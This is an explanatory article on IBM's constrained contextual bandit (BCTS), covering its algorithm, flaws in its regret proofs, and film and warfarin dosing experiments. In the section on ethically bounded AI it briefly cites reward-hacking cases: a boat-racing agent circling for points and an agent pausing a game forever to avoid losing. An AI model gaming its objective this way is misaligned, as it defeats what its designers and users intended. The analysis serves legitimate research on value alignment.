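# Learning behavioral constraints in online AI: IBM's constrained contextual bandit approach

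## What problem was the method meant to solve, and how did it fit Francesca Rossi's research?

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS) is an algorithm for agents that make recommendations and must follow limits learned only from examples. Three researchers at IBM and one at Tulane University published it in 2019. In their running example, a parent sets up a child's new account on a film service and marks some films as fine to watch and others as off limits. Without further input from the parent, the service then has to learn what the child likes while avoiding the kind of film the parent would have refused, including films the parent never looked at.

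The child may love those films, and a service that learns only from the child's ratings will learn to recommend them. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, use the term "behavioral constraints" for limits on what the agent may do that are independent of the reward it collects. In their other example, a doctor may want a decision-support system to leave out a usually effective drug because of its effect on a patient's quality of life.

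### Learning from reward alone

The group started from the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them, and each arm pays out at its own average rate. The gambler knows none of the rates and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. For the film service, each arm is a film it could recommend, and the reward is the rating that comes back. The service gets no rating from the child for the films it does not recommend.

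Suppose the service has recommended three cartoons and a nature documentary, and the viewer liked one of the cartoons. It can recommend similar cartoons, which researchers call exploiting, or risk recommending a western, which they call exploring. An agent that only exploits may keep recommending a mediocre option that it happened to try early, while one that only explores never uses what it learns. Bandit algorithms balance the two, usually by exploring a lot at first and less as their estimates become more reliable.

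Researchers score these algorithms by regret, the reward an agent missed by not making the best choices. If the best film would have earned five stars and the agent's pick earned three, the regret for that round is two stars. Some regret is unavoidable while the agent learns, so researchers check whether the average regret per round shrinks as it gains experience.

In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice. The context might be a user's profile, or a patient's age, sex and other medicines. The agent learns how reward depends on the context, so experience with one twelve-year-old helps it choose for the next. Context matters for the constraint too, because a film that is wrong for a twelve-year-old may be suitable for an adult in the same house.

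### Limits that nobody wrote down

Balakrishnan and colleagues review earlier work on constrained bandits to show what it leaves out. Much of that work concerns budgets. Some algorithms cap how often, or for how long, an agent may pull an arm. In "bandits with knapsacks", every pull uses up some of a limited supply of resources. Bouneffouf, with other co-authors, had studied an agent that may look at only a few features of the context in each round, which matters in a clinical trial where collecting every measurement is costly. In all of these, the agent receives the limit before it starts.

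Matroid bandits can handle more complex limits (a matroid is a mathematical structure that can define which combinations of items are allowed). They would have suited the film service if it knew the parent's rules and received the parent's feedback after making recommendations. Conservative bandits keep total reward above a minimum level. An advertiser can use one to try new advertisements without letting revenue fall below a set amount. This would not meet the parent's need, because the parent wants certain films never to appear, however high the service's average rating is.

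The most similar problem is probably the contextual bandit with history, in which the agent also starts with examples of past behavior. Unlike the parent's examples, though, these concern the same reward that the agent will later pursue. An agent can't use a record of what the child enjoyed last year to work out what the parent would refuse.

The remaining case, Balakrishnan and colleagues argue, is one in which the agent has only examples of good and bad conduct, and the teacher may be gone by the time the agent starts work. The teacher's absence is the harder condition, because the child's ratings correct the agent's estimate of the child's taste but not its estimate of the constraint. If the agent wrongly learns during teaching that the parent objects to horror but not to violent action films, it will keep recommending violent action films.

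Asking parents for their rules works for some services, and people can already block a news outlet or a category by name. Nicholas Mattei, one of the paper's four authors, told VentureBeat in 2018 (*IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*) that explicit rules are easy to define, but that with vast amounts of online material "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". For example, most parents could pick out films with "too much violence", but few could define the phrase in terms a program could apply.

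However, the setup needs one person to set the limits and another to use the service, and many online services have only the user. Mattei conceded that when people set their own limits, "if you can express them, you can also override them." Someone who asks a phone for less news can later change the setting back. VentureBeat suggested giving the controls to a friend or relative, which would recreate the parent-and-child arrangement.

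### Rules or examples

Balakrishnan and colleagues place their work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical principles or other constraints into how machines make decisions. One of its main tasks is value alignment, which means ensuring that an agent pursues only goals that fit human values. Even if people agreed on those values, someone would still have to build them into the machine.

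Researchers distinguish two ways to constrain a machine's behavior. In a top-down approach, people write explicit rules. For example, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz designed a system in which a robot checks a list of conditions before obeying an order, including whether it knows how to do the task and whether doing it would violate a norm. In a bottom-up approach, people supply examples of right and wrong conduct, as a parent does by marking films as suitable or unsuitable, and the machine generalizes from them.

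Written rules are hard for machines to follow. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, give the example of "don't kill", which no programmer can translate into motor commands unless the machine can recognize which movements would amount to killing in the situation at hand. Even a good set of rules will sometimes produce an unacceptable result when a machine applies it to the letter, and will sometimes not cover a case that its writers did not foresee. Greene and colleagues cite Aristotle's view that a judge needs equity as well as law, meaning the judgment to correct a rule when it gives the wrong result and to decide cases the rules don't cover. Rossi was blunter in *Moral Preferences*, a talk from the same year, where she gave top-down rules a future "in very narrow domains only".

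In the same talk, she also criticized the alternative, noting that a machine that learns by watching people could miss basic ethical principles. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) raised two more concerns in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*. A module that has learned ethics from sample dilemmas may be unable to explain why it judged one action better than another, and it will carry over any bias or gaps in its data.

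Two years later, Rossi co-authored a bottom-up method to which both worries apply. They are less serious in the film case, because the parent decides what the child may watch and the examples do not have to capture some wider moral truth. But the examples can still be too few or too similar.

### From preferences to ethics

Rossi came to this work from constraint reasoning and the study of preferences, which she had researched for many years as a professor at the University of Padova. In constraint reasoning, a person describes a problem by stating which combinations of choices are allowed, and a general-purpose solver looks for one. In a 2019 interview with ACM, the professional society for computing, she noted that the field had recently begun to use machine learning to learn the constraints themselves.

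Rossi turned to ethics in 2015, when she spent a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute as the only computer scientist among about fifty fellows. She told the Carnegie Council that the others had no interest in her latest theorem and kept asking what AI would do to society.

Rossi's working hypothesis was that ethical principles and preferences have the same form. Both put possible actions in order of priority, so the tools that computer scientists had built for preferences might also work for ethical principles. Loreggia and colleagues show how this could work for deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules. If each rule becomes a constraint, an action is permissible when it is one of several solutions to the constraint problem, obligatory when it is the only solution, and impermissible when it is not a solution. Utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total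 benefit, maps onto constraints with costs attached, where the solver looks for the lowest total cost. The fit is loose in places, and Loreggia and colleagues admit that Kant's own tests for an action look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations.

By January 2017 this had become a funded project with partners in philosophy, psychology and robotics. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017), a set of slides reporting on the project, lists "learning ethical principles" among the planned steps and morality as a distance between preference orderings among future directions. The bandit fits the planned step, and the CP-net method, which comes next, fits the future direction.

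In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2019) present the bandit as their example of the bottom-up approach and CP-nets as their example of the top-down one. They argue that an AI system is useful on ill-defined problems because it can find its own route to a goal, but that some of those routes are ones nobody wants. They cite a program in a boat-racing game that went in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of racing, and another that paused a game forever to avoid losing. A "bounded" system keeps its freedom within limits that people set.

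The boat race and the film service pose slightly different problems, though. In the boat race, the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, and a better score might have fixed the problem. The child's ratings may measure the child's enjoyment perfectly, but a second person also has a say in which films the child sees.

### Two networks and two thresholds

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a compact record of what somebody prefers when each option has several features. Its statements, such as "if the main course is meat, red wine is better than white", compare options that are otherwise the same. In a worked example from Rossi's 2016 talk, a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, red wine with meat, and peaches to strawberries. Those four statements are enough to find the best of the eight possible dinners by choosing the main course first (fish), then the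 wine that goes with it (white), then the fruit (peaches).

The statements do not rank every pair of options. Fish with red wine and peaches is one step down from the best dinner, and so is fish with white wine and strawberries, but the statements do not determine which of the two is worse. They still save a lot of work when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 options, and a short list of statements can order many of them.

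The method uses two of these networks over the same options, one for the user's preferences and one for the ethical priorities. Similarly, a person on a diet has one ranking of dishes based on taste and another based on the doctor's advice.

The agent then needs to know how far apart the two are. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, calculate the distance by comparing how the networks order pairs of options. A pair adds 0 if both networks order it the same way or neither orders it, 1 if they order it in opposite ways, and a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one orders it. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one network orders gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the order by taste is steak, pasta, salad and the doctor's order is pasta, steak, salad, they differ on one of three pairs, so the distance is one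 third.

This count becomes impractical for anything bigger than a menu, because every extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of options. In general, no fast procedure can even tell whether the distance is zero, unless the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is false. Loreggia and colleagues therefore devised two shortcuts that work from the statements without listing the options. In their experiments, the average error never exceeded 10%.

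The agent first compares this distance with a threshold. If the preferences are close enough to the ethical priorities, it follows the preferences. Otherwise, it moves down the user's preference ordering until it reaches a satisfactory compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between individual decisions, determines what counts as satisfactory. For example, a diner whose tastes nearly match the doctor's advice gets their favorite dish, while one who wants steak at every meal gets something further down their list that the doctor could accept.

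The first check is coarse because it compares whole networks, so an agent can pass it and still pick an option that the ethical network ranks below another. Rossi and Mattei give no value for either threshold, though the strictness of the scheme depends on both. Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reports an experiment in which decisions that conformed to the ethical priorities were not significantly worse by the user's own preferences. That is encouraging, though any loss to the user must depend on how sharply the two networks conflict.

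Like the bandit, the CP-net method keeps preferences and ethics separate. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, give two reasons for this. A designer can then decide how to combine them, and different parties can supply them, as in the example of the parent and the child. Someone has to write the ethical CP-net statement by statement, but anyone can then look up which statement made the agent pass over the steak. With the bandit, the parent doesn't have to write these statements, but there is no such explanation to look up, only estimates learned from examples.

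### What Rossi and Mattei left open

Each method uses a single technique for both of its containers, learning in the bandit and logic in the CP-nets. Rossi and Mattei find this convenient but do not expect it to last. A hospital may have written rules of conduct and a treatment goal that only data can specify, and they do not know how to measure the distance between written rules and a learned policy (a rule for which action to take in each situation). They also do not know how to work out ethical guarantees for a combined system from the guarantees for its parts. A connected home may exceed its limits even if every device in it stays within its own, so they think it risky to combine many such systems until this is solved.

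Another question was which ethics to build into machines. The IBM work treated ethical priorities as deontological constraints, rules about what an agent must or must not do. People are less consistent and switch between ethical theories. According to *Building ethically aligned AI* (2019), an article from IBM Research, a joint team with MIT was gathering data on how people do this so that the same switching could be built into machines. Rossi and Mattei also wonder whether human values suit machines at all, since machines can do things people cannot and lack the guilt and empathy that help restrain people.

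It is hard to say who should decide where the boundary lies, because norms differ between cultures and change over time. In *AI Ethics*, a lecture given in Milan in September 2019, Rossi (2019) called the origin of the values the "elephant in the room". Rossi and Mattei say that researchers should work it out together with social scientists, consumer groups, policy makers and the communities that the systems affect. The film service doesn't need this process because a parent already has authority over what a child watches, but a company that recommends films to adults in many countries has nobody with that authority.

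## How does the agent learn constraints and weigh them against reward?

BCTS learns a parent's limits and a child's tastes by running a standard algorithm, contextual Thompson sampling, twice. The first run learns from the parent which films are allowed, and the second learns from the child which ones the child enjoys. For every recommendation, the agent adds the two scores, using a weight that a person has set.

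### Contextual Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, an agent randomly draws one plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and takes the arm with the highest draw. It explores less as its estimates become more certain, so no one has to schedule the decline. Suppose the agent estimates that a cartoon is worth 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a western it has barely tried is worth 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve, it picks the western about 37% of the time. If further ratings leave the western's estimate at 0.5 but cut its standard deviation to 0.05, the agent picks it only about 8% of the time.

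Thompson sampling dates from 1933, and researchers have rediscovered it several times since. It worked well in online advertising and news recommendation before anyone could explain why in theory. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, gave the first regret guarantees for contextual problems, and the IBM group built on their version.

The agent sees each situation as a list of d numbers, the context vector c. Each arm k has its own list of d weights, μₖ, and the model assumes that the expected reward is linear:

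expected reward of arm k = μₖ · c

The dot means multiplying each number in the context by its weight and adding the results. If the context records whether the viewer is a child and whether it is evening (1 for yes, 0 for no), a film with weights 0.5 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.7 for a child in the evening and 0.5 for a child in the afternoon.

The agent does not know the weights. For each arm it holds a Gaussian (bell-curve) belief about them, N(mₖ, v²Bₖ⁻¹), where mₖ is its best estimate and the matrix Bₖ records how often, and in which contexts, it has tried the arm. At the start mₖ is all zeros and Bₖ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A running total fₖ also starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

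1. Draw a weight vector wₖ for every arm from N(mₖ, v²Bₖ⁻¹).
2. Choose the arm with the largest wₖ · c.
3. Observe the reward r of that arm.
4. Update that arm's belief: add ccᵀ to Bₖ (the table of products of every pair of numbers in c), add r × c to fₖ, and set mₖ = Bₖ⁻¹fₖ.

A simple example has a single feature that always equals 1. After one rating of 0.8, Bₖ is 2 and fₖ is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.4. After nine such ratings, the estimate is 7.2/10, or 0.72, and the standard deviation has fallen from v to about v/3. The estimate approaches 0.8 from below because the starting belief counts as one extra rating of zero.

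The number v scales the uncertainty and therefore how much the agent explores. Balakrishnan and colleagues give it as v = R√((24/z) · d · ln(1/γ)), where R reflects the noise in the rewards, γ is the allowed chance that the regret guarantee fails, and z is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent uses the bell curve only to make choices. Agrawal and Goyal proved that their guarantee holds even when the real rewards follow another distribution, within limits on how noisy they are.

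In Agrawal and Goyal's model, each arm has its own context and all arms share one weight vector. The IBM group's only change was to have the arms share a context and give each arm its own weight vector. The older theorem still applies if one joins the K weight vectors end to end, but the d in its bound then becomes K × d. With 100 arms and 10 features, that means 1,000 unknown weights instead of 10, but the IBM group's theorems still use 10.

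### Teaching, then recommending

In the teaching phase, the agent makes N choices. For each one, the teacher presents a context, the agent picks an arm, and the teacher tells it whether that choice was allowed. The agent treats the answer as a reward and runs the four steps above. This gives it a second belief for each arm, N(mₖᵉ, v²B̂ₖ⁻¹), about what the teacher permits.

During teaching, the agent proposes films and the parent approves or rejects them. Rossi told VentureBeat that the team had also experimented with examples that expressed priorities instead of a yes or no. The formulas allow this because the feedback can be any number from 0 to 1.

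Thompson sampling may not be the best way to pick the questions, however. It favors films with high scores, and here a high score means the parent's approval, so as the lessons go on the agent increasingly proposes films it already expects the parent to accept. It learns less about the films the parent would refuse, which the child's ratings may later lead it to recommend. The group also tried an agent that picks its questions at random.

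In the online phase the teacher is gone. For every arm, the agent draws one weight vector from its belief about reward and another from its belief about the constraint, and multiplies each by the context to get two scores. It then picks the arm with the highest value of

σ × reward score + (1 − σ) × constraint score

where σ is the online weight, σ_online in the paper. At 0 the agent follows only the learned constraint, and at 1 only the reward. After the choice it observes the child's rating and updates its belief about reward. Its belief about the constraint stays as the teacher left it.

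This formula makes sense only if a high constraint score means "allowed". Balakrishnan and colleagues introduce the teacher's feedback as a signal of whether a choice is allowed, but a few lines later they describe the same quantity as a violation that the agent should minimize. In their film data 0 means forbidden, which fits the formula, so a high score means "allowed" from here on. The behavioral error E(T) is then the number of rounds in which the agent picks something forbidden.

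Drawing constraint scores at random also causes a problem in the online phase, because the agent gets no feedback on the constraint. Random draws help an agent that will get feedback, since a high draw can lead it to try an arm and learn from the result. Without feedback, the agent learns nothing from the draws and their spread never shrinks, but they can still change which arm it picks. Suppose two films have average constraint scores of 0.9 (allowed) and 0.1 (forbidden), with rewards of 0.3 and 0.9. At σ = 0.5, the allowed film has the higher combined score on average. But if each constraint score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent picks the forbidden film about 32% of the time, and this rate doesn't fall in later rounds. Using the average constraint score instead of a draw would remove this noise.

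### When reward outbids the constraint

Leaving the noise aside, the same two films show what σ does.

| σ | Allowed film (reward 0.3, constraint 0.9) | Forbidden film (reward 0.9, constraint 0.1) | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | allowed |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | allowed |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | allowed |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.70 | forbidden |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | forbidden |

The forbidden film leads by 0.6 on reward and trails by 0.8 on the constraint, so the two films' totals are equal at σ = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change which film the agent picks, but raising it slightly past 0.57 makes the agent pick the forbidden one.

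The value of σ at which the agent switches to the forbidden film also depends on how well it learned the constraints. If the teacher gave only a few examples and the constraint scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the forbidden film scores only 0.2 lower, and the agent switches at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With the same parent's rule and the same child's taste, an agent set to σ = 0.5 therefore obeys the rule in the earlier example but breaks it in this one.

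The learned "constraint" is therefore one weighted term in a sum, and a high enough reward can outweigh it. It would work as a strict limit at any σ below 0.5 in the ideal case where the agent scored every allowed film at exactly 1 and every forbidden one at exactly 0, and reward scores stayed between 0 and 1. No forbidden film could then win while an allowed one was available.

A linear model often can't produce such clean scores, even with unlimited lessons. Suppose a parent allows a certain horror film unless a child is watching without a parent in the room. The rule depends on the combination of two facts, but the model can only add a separate contribution from each. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit (with a constant term) gives the forbidden situation a score of 0.25 instead of 0. Someone could add a feature for the combination, but they would have to know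 that the combination matters, and the method is meant for parents who can't spell out their rules.

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues also described BCTS in *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*, 2019), again with a regret bound and tests in two domains. "Priorities" is arguably a better word than "constraints" for something that reward can outweigh.

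### Two theorems about regret

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on BCTS's regret, each of which holds with probability 1 − γ. Both build on an existing bound for plain contextual Thompson sampling. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives that bound, up to a constant factor, as

(d²/z) × √(T¹⁺ᶻ) × ln(Td) × ln(1/γ)

where T is the number of rounds. The important part is the power of T. With z = 0.5, total regret grows at most like T to the power 0.75, apart from the logarithm, so sixteen times as many rounds bring about eight times the regret and the average per round halves. Growth of this kind, slower than T itself, is called sublinear, and it means that the agent's average regret shrinks toward zero. Agrawal and Goyal's revised analysis improved the rate to roughly the square root of T.

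The IBM paper gives this bound with dγ in place of d², and ln(T)d in place of ln(Td). The γ must be a mistake, because a guarantee that holds more often should be looser, but the printed bound is about five times smaller at 99% certainty than at 90%.

Theorem 1 compares BCTS with an ideal agent that knows the true rewards and cares about nothing else. In outline, the bound is

σ × (Thompson sampling bound) + (1 − σ) × c_max × T × (gap between the two policies)

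where c_max is the length of the longest context vector. The second term grows in proportion to T, as one would expect. A child who loves horror films loses about the same amount of enjoyment each time the agent holds one back, and no amount of learning reduces that loss. The term disappears at σ = 1, where the agent ignores the constraint altogether.

According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, the bound also reduces to the one for plain Thompson sampling when the constrained policy and the reward-maximizing policy are close to each other. That would make sense, since a parent who objects only to films the child dislikes takes away nothing the child wants. But this requires the bound to measure the difference between the policies, and the theorem as printed uses the norm (the length) of a sum, ‖μ̃*_max + μᵉ_min‖. If both policies have the same weights, with a length of 1, their difference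 is 0 but their sum has a length of 2. The proof starts from a difference and turns it into a sum only in the last step. A sum of the two largest lengths is a valid upper limit on the length of a difference, but it stays large even when the policies agree.

A more serious weakness is that the proof calculates regret by subtracting the agent's blended score from the best available reward, when it should subtract the reward of the film the agent picked. In the example above, at σ = 0.5, the best reward is 0.9 and the agent's blended score is 0.60, so the proof gives a regret of 0.3. The film the child got has a reward of 0.3, so the regret should be 0.6.

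Theorem 2 uses a different ideal agent, which knows the true rewards and constraint scores and maximizes a weighted mix of them, with its own ideal weight σ*. The regret bound has two terms, one for the T online rounds and one for the N teaching rounds, each a multiple of the Thompson sampling bound. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that regret is sublinear in both T and N. This is the more favorable result, because an agent no longer incurs regret for giving up reward that the ideal agent would also give up.

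The sublinear regret result can't hold for every setting of σ, though. Suppose the agent has learned both scores perfectly, the designer has set σ to 0.5, and σ* is 0.75. The agent picks the allowed film every time, and the ideal agent picks the forbidden one. Under the ideal agent's weighting, the allowed film is worth 0.45 and the forbidden one 0.70, so the agent loses 0.25 in every round and its regret grows in proportion to T. The result needs σ to match σ*, or at least lead to the same choices, and the designer isn't told what σ* is.

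The teaching term is also hard to interpret. It adds up the agent's regret during teaching, when no child is watching. The parent cares about the error that remains afterward, because the agent carries it into every online round. The printed term does not depend on T and grows with more teaching, whereas one would expect it to grow with T and shrink as the teacher adds examples.

Both proofs also apply the Thompson sampling bound to BCTS, though nobody has proved that the bound holds for it. Plain Thompson sampling chooses arms using only its reward draws, so it keeps testing any arm that might be the best. In BCTS, the constraint score can keep the agent from choosing an arm whose reward it has rarely observed.

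Even if all of these problems were fixed, neither theorem would limit the number of violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues define the behavioral error E(T), but neither bound includes it. Theorem 1 is most favorable at σ = 1, where the agent ignores the parent. The ideal agent in Theorem 2 may itself break the rule, as it does in the example with σ* = 0.75, so an agent could have zero regret and still recommend a forbidden film in every round. Any evidence that BCTS obeys its constraints therefore has to come from tests.

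### Who sets the weight

The parent's protection depends on σ as much as on the lessons, so it matters who chooses σ. The conference paper gives the choice to the "system designer" in one place and to "the user" in another, and these could be people with opposite interests. Both the child and a streaming company that earns more when children watch more have a reason to set σ high.

In July 2018 the group demonstrated the system at IJCAI, a large AI conference. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an interactive interface for film recommendation. According to VentureBeat, the interface had a slider that let parents set the balance between the ethical principles and the child's preferences.

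The demonstration system could also highlight the features of the context that it predicted would be more rewarding or more in line with the constraints. A linear model suits this because its score is the sum of one contribution from each feature. Highlighting can show a parent that "horror" lowered a film's constraint score, but it can't show why the parent objected to horror or whether the agent learned the right constraint from the examples.

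IBM applied for a patent on a broader version that summer. *Constrained Decision-making And Explanation Of A Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2020) claims a system that blends a constrained policy with a reward-based one and lists the factors behind each decision. The constrained policy may be ethical or legal, or express values or preferences. The first claim also requires the decision to comply with "one or more constraints" of that policy, which a weighted sum alone doesn't ensure.

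A slider is easy to use but hard to interpret, because the protection it gives depends on how far apart the agent has learned to score allowed and forbidden films and on how much the child likes the forbidden ones. The slider's position shows neither, so a middle setting may not give the moderate protection a parent might reasonably expect. The parent could find a safe setting by trying several and checking the recommendations, but that requires some of the supervision that the lessons were supposed to replace.

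The arrangement also works only if the person being restrained can't control the slider. That condition fails in the case Mattei raised, where people set their own limits, because they can move the slider to 1 and the constraints the agent has learned immediately stop having any effect.

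## How well did it work on films and drug doses?

The evidence that BCTS obeys its constraints comes from two simulations. In one, an agent recommended films and gave up little reward to stay within the limits it had learned. In the other, it chose doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and obeying the constraint made it miss the correct dose for about one patient in six.

### The film test

Balakrishnan and colleagues used MovieLens 20M, a public collection of 20 million ratings of some 27,000 films by about 138,000 people. They kept the 100 people who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. These people had not rated every film, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings from other users' ratings and rounded the estimates to the nearest half star.

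The data contain no parental rules or user ages. GroupLens' *ml-20m README* (2016) states that the collection includes no demographic information. The researchers therefore invented both. They gave each user a random age band, from 12–17 up to 65 and over, in proportion to the US population. They then made a table of seven age bands by ten genres (the paper names only nine), marking each pair as allowed or forbidden. If the table forbids horror for the youngest band, it also forbids horror comedies for that band.

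The simulation reversed the parent's problem, which is to find a film that suits a particular child. In each round, the agent was given a film's genres and picked one of the 100 users to recommend it to, so the users were the arms and the film was the context. If a film was wrong for one user, the agent could recommend it to someone else.

The researchers set aside 200 films for teaching. The agent proposed a user for each film, and the table supplied the answer a parent would have given. The number of lessons, N, ranged from 5,000 to 100,000. The agent then recommended other films 50,000 times. For comparison, a "constraint mask" agent received the true table and never picked a forbidden user, though it still had to learn the ratings. All results are averages over five runs, each with a different set of teaching films.

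These are the figures for 100,000 lessons when the agent picked users at random during teaching:

| Agent | Average regret per round | Violations in 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 |

The agent that followed only the ratings broke the constraints in 55% of rounds. Giving the constraint half the weight cut that rate to 0.4% and raised regret only from 0.181 to 0.193. Giving it a quarter of the weight removed 91% of the violations with no visible loss of reward.

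The agent probably lost so little reward by obeying the constraints because it had 100 users to choose from. It could usually find an adult who would rate a film almost as highly as a teenager would. A service with one child's account can't switch to another user, so it has to look for another film.

According to the paper's text, the agent with σ = 0.25 made no behavioral errors and had lower regret than the mask, but the table lists 4.6 violations per run for it. The agent with no violations was the one with σ = 0, and its regret was higher than the mask's. No agent in the film tables had both zero violations and lower regret than the mask.

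A rate of 4.6 in 50,000 is still tiny, but the agent's lead of 0.007 over the mask is too small to mean much. The mask doesn't use the lessons, so its regret should be about the same however many there are, but it ranges from 0.207 to 0.229 across the film results. The agents with σ = 1 don't use the lessons either, and their violations range from 22,007 to 27,654. Perhaps the researchers drew new ages between runs. An agent that optimizes only for ratings will favor the most generous raters, so its violations depend heavily on those few people's ages.

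The lead at σ = 0.5 is larger (0.036) and harder to attribute to chance. Knowing the constraints exactly should be an advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper defines them, 212 violations could add at most 0.004 to the average reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not explain the rest of the lead.

### Random lessons worked better

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose its proposals to the teacher. On films, this worked worse than choosing at random. At σ = 0, the Thompson sampling agent made 787 violations after 5,000 lessons and 489 after 100,000, with no steady decline in between. With random lessons, the count fell from 177 to zero. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 lessons, the Thompson sampling agent made 542 violations, compared with 4.6 for the agent taught with random lessons. The difference disappeared at σ = 0.75, where reward dominates and both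 agents made about 2,400 violations.

This is to be expected if Thompson sampling mostly proposes what the teacher will accept, although Balakrishnan and colleagues call it surprising. Other research on bandits suggests the same.

Deshmukh, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits*, studied a similar problem on small satellites, where mistakes don't count while the agent is learning. A satellite carries several magnetic sensors and has to pick the most accurate one, but it can check its choice only in parts of its orbit. Their algorithm narrows the choice to two candidates and tries the one it is less sure about. It did considerably better than algorithms designed to keep regret low while learning.

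There is also a theoretical reason. For bandits without context, *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a tighter limit on an algorithm's regret during exploration weakens the best possible guarantee on its error afterward. When there are many rounds, trying every arm equally often is a good benchmark. *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling* (2023) adds that Thompson sampling is suboptimal for pure exploration in linear bandits because it explores greedily. None of these works tested constraint learning, so applying their results to BCTS is an inference, but its teaching phase has the features they describe.

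Random choice is also unlikely to be the best way to teach. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses the contexts as well as the arms. In a clinical trial, this would mean recruiting the most informative patients. The algorithm needed fewer samples than the methods it was compared with, on both joke recommendation and warfarin dosing. A film service could similarly ask the parent about the films it would learn most from. In BCTS, however, the teacher picks the film and the agent picks only the user.

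### Warfarin, where obedience costs reward

Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to internal bleeding, and the right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over a few weeks. Bastani and Bayati (2015) explain in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* that warfarin dosing suits a bandit experiment because public records give the dose each of 5,528 patients eventually needed. Researchers can therefore score any dose an agent picks, including one the patient never received. The IBM group cites their study and probably used the same records, though its paper doesn't name the dataset.

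The agent received 39 features of each patient, such as age, sex and interacting drugs, chose a low, medium or high dose of warfarin, and earned a reward if the choice was correct. To create a constraint, Balakrishnan and colleagues invented two more features and assigned them to patients at random. They supposed that warfarin would badly reduce the quality of life of patients with both features, so they forbade it for those patients and added a fourth option, "no dose". Each run lasted 20,000 rounds.

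This agent can't refer the decision to someone else. When a patient has both features, the only permitted choice is "no dose", which earns no reward. The reward doesn't include the quality of life that the constraint is meant to protect, so obeying the constraint always looks like a loss.

The paper doesn't calculate how large that loss should be or say how many patients had both features, but some arithmetic on its results gives a good idea. Suppose half the patients have each feature, so that a quarter have both. An agent that ignores the constraint should then commit about 5,000 violations in 20,000 rounds, and the agents with σ = 1 committed about 5,100. Their regret was about 0.367, which means they picked the correct dose 63.3% of the time. An obedient agent gives up that 63.3% for a quarter of its patients, so its regret should be

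0.367 + 0.25 × 0.633 ≈ 0.525

The mask's regret was between 0.525 and 0.528. Almost all of the gap between the two agents therefore comes from the constraint, and the mask doses the remaining patients about as well as the unconstrained agent. In a 2018 preprint, Balakrishnan and colleagues called these constraints "orthogonal to the rewards". They corrected this in the conference version, which states that the two overlap.

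With random teaching and 100,000 lessons, the results were:

| Agent | Average regret per round | Violations in 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0.526 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.525 | 170 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| σ = 1 | 0.367 | 5,114 |

At σ = 0.25 the agent did as well as the mask and gave warfarin in 170 of the roughly 5,000 cases where it shouldn't have. At σ = 0.5 it wrongly gave warfarin in 4,151 of them. On films, σ = 0.5 had kept violations below half a percent, so a designer who tuned σ on one problem could not safely reuse that value on the other.

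The switch also came at a lower σ than it would have with perfectly learned constraints. If the agent had scored "no dose" at 1 and a forbidden dose at 0, it would have chosen the forbidden dose for the average patient only above σ = 1/(1 + 0.633), or about 0.61. The learned scores must have been less than 1 apart. One likely reason is that the constraint depends on a combination of two features, which a linear model can't represent exactly.

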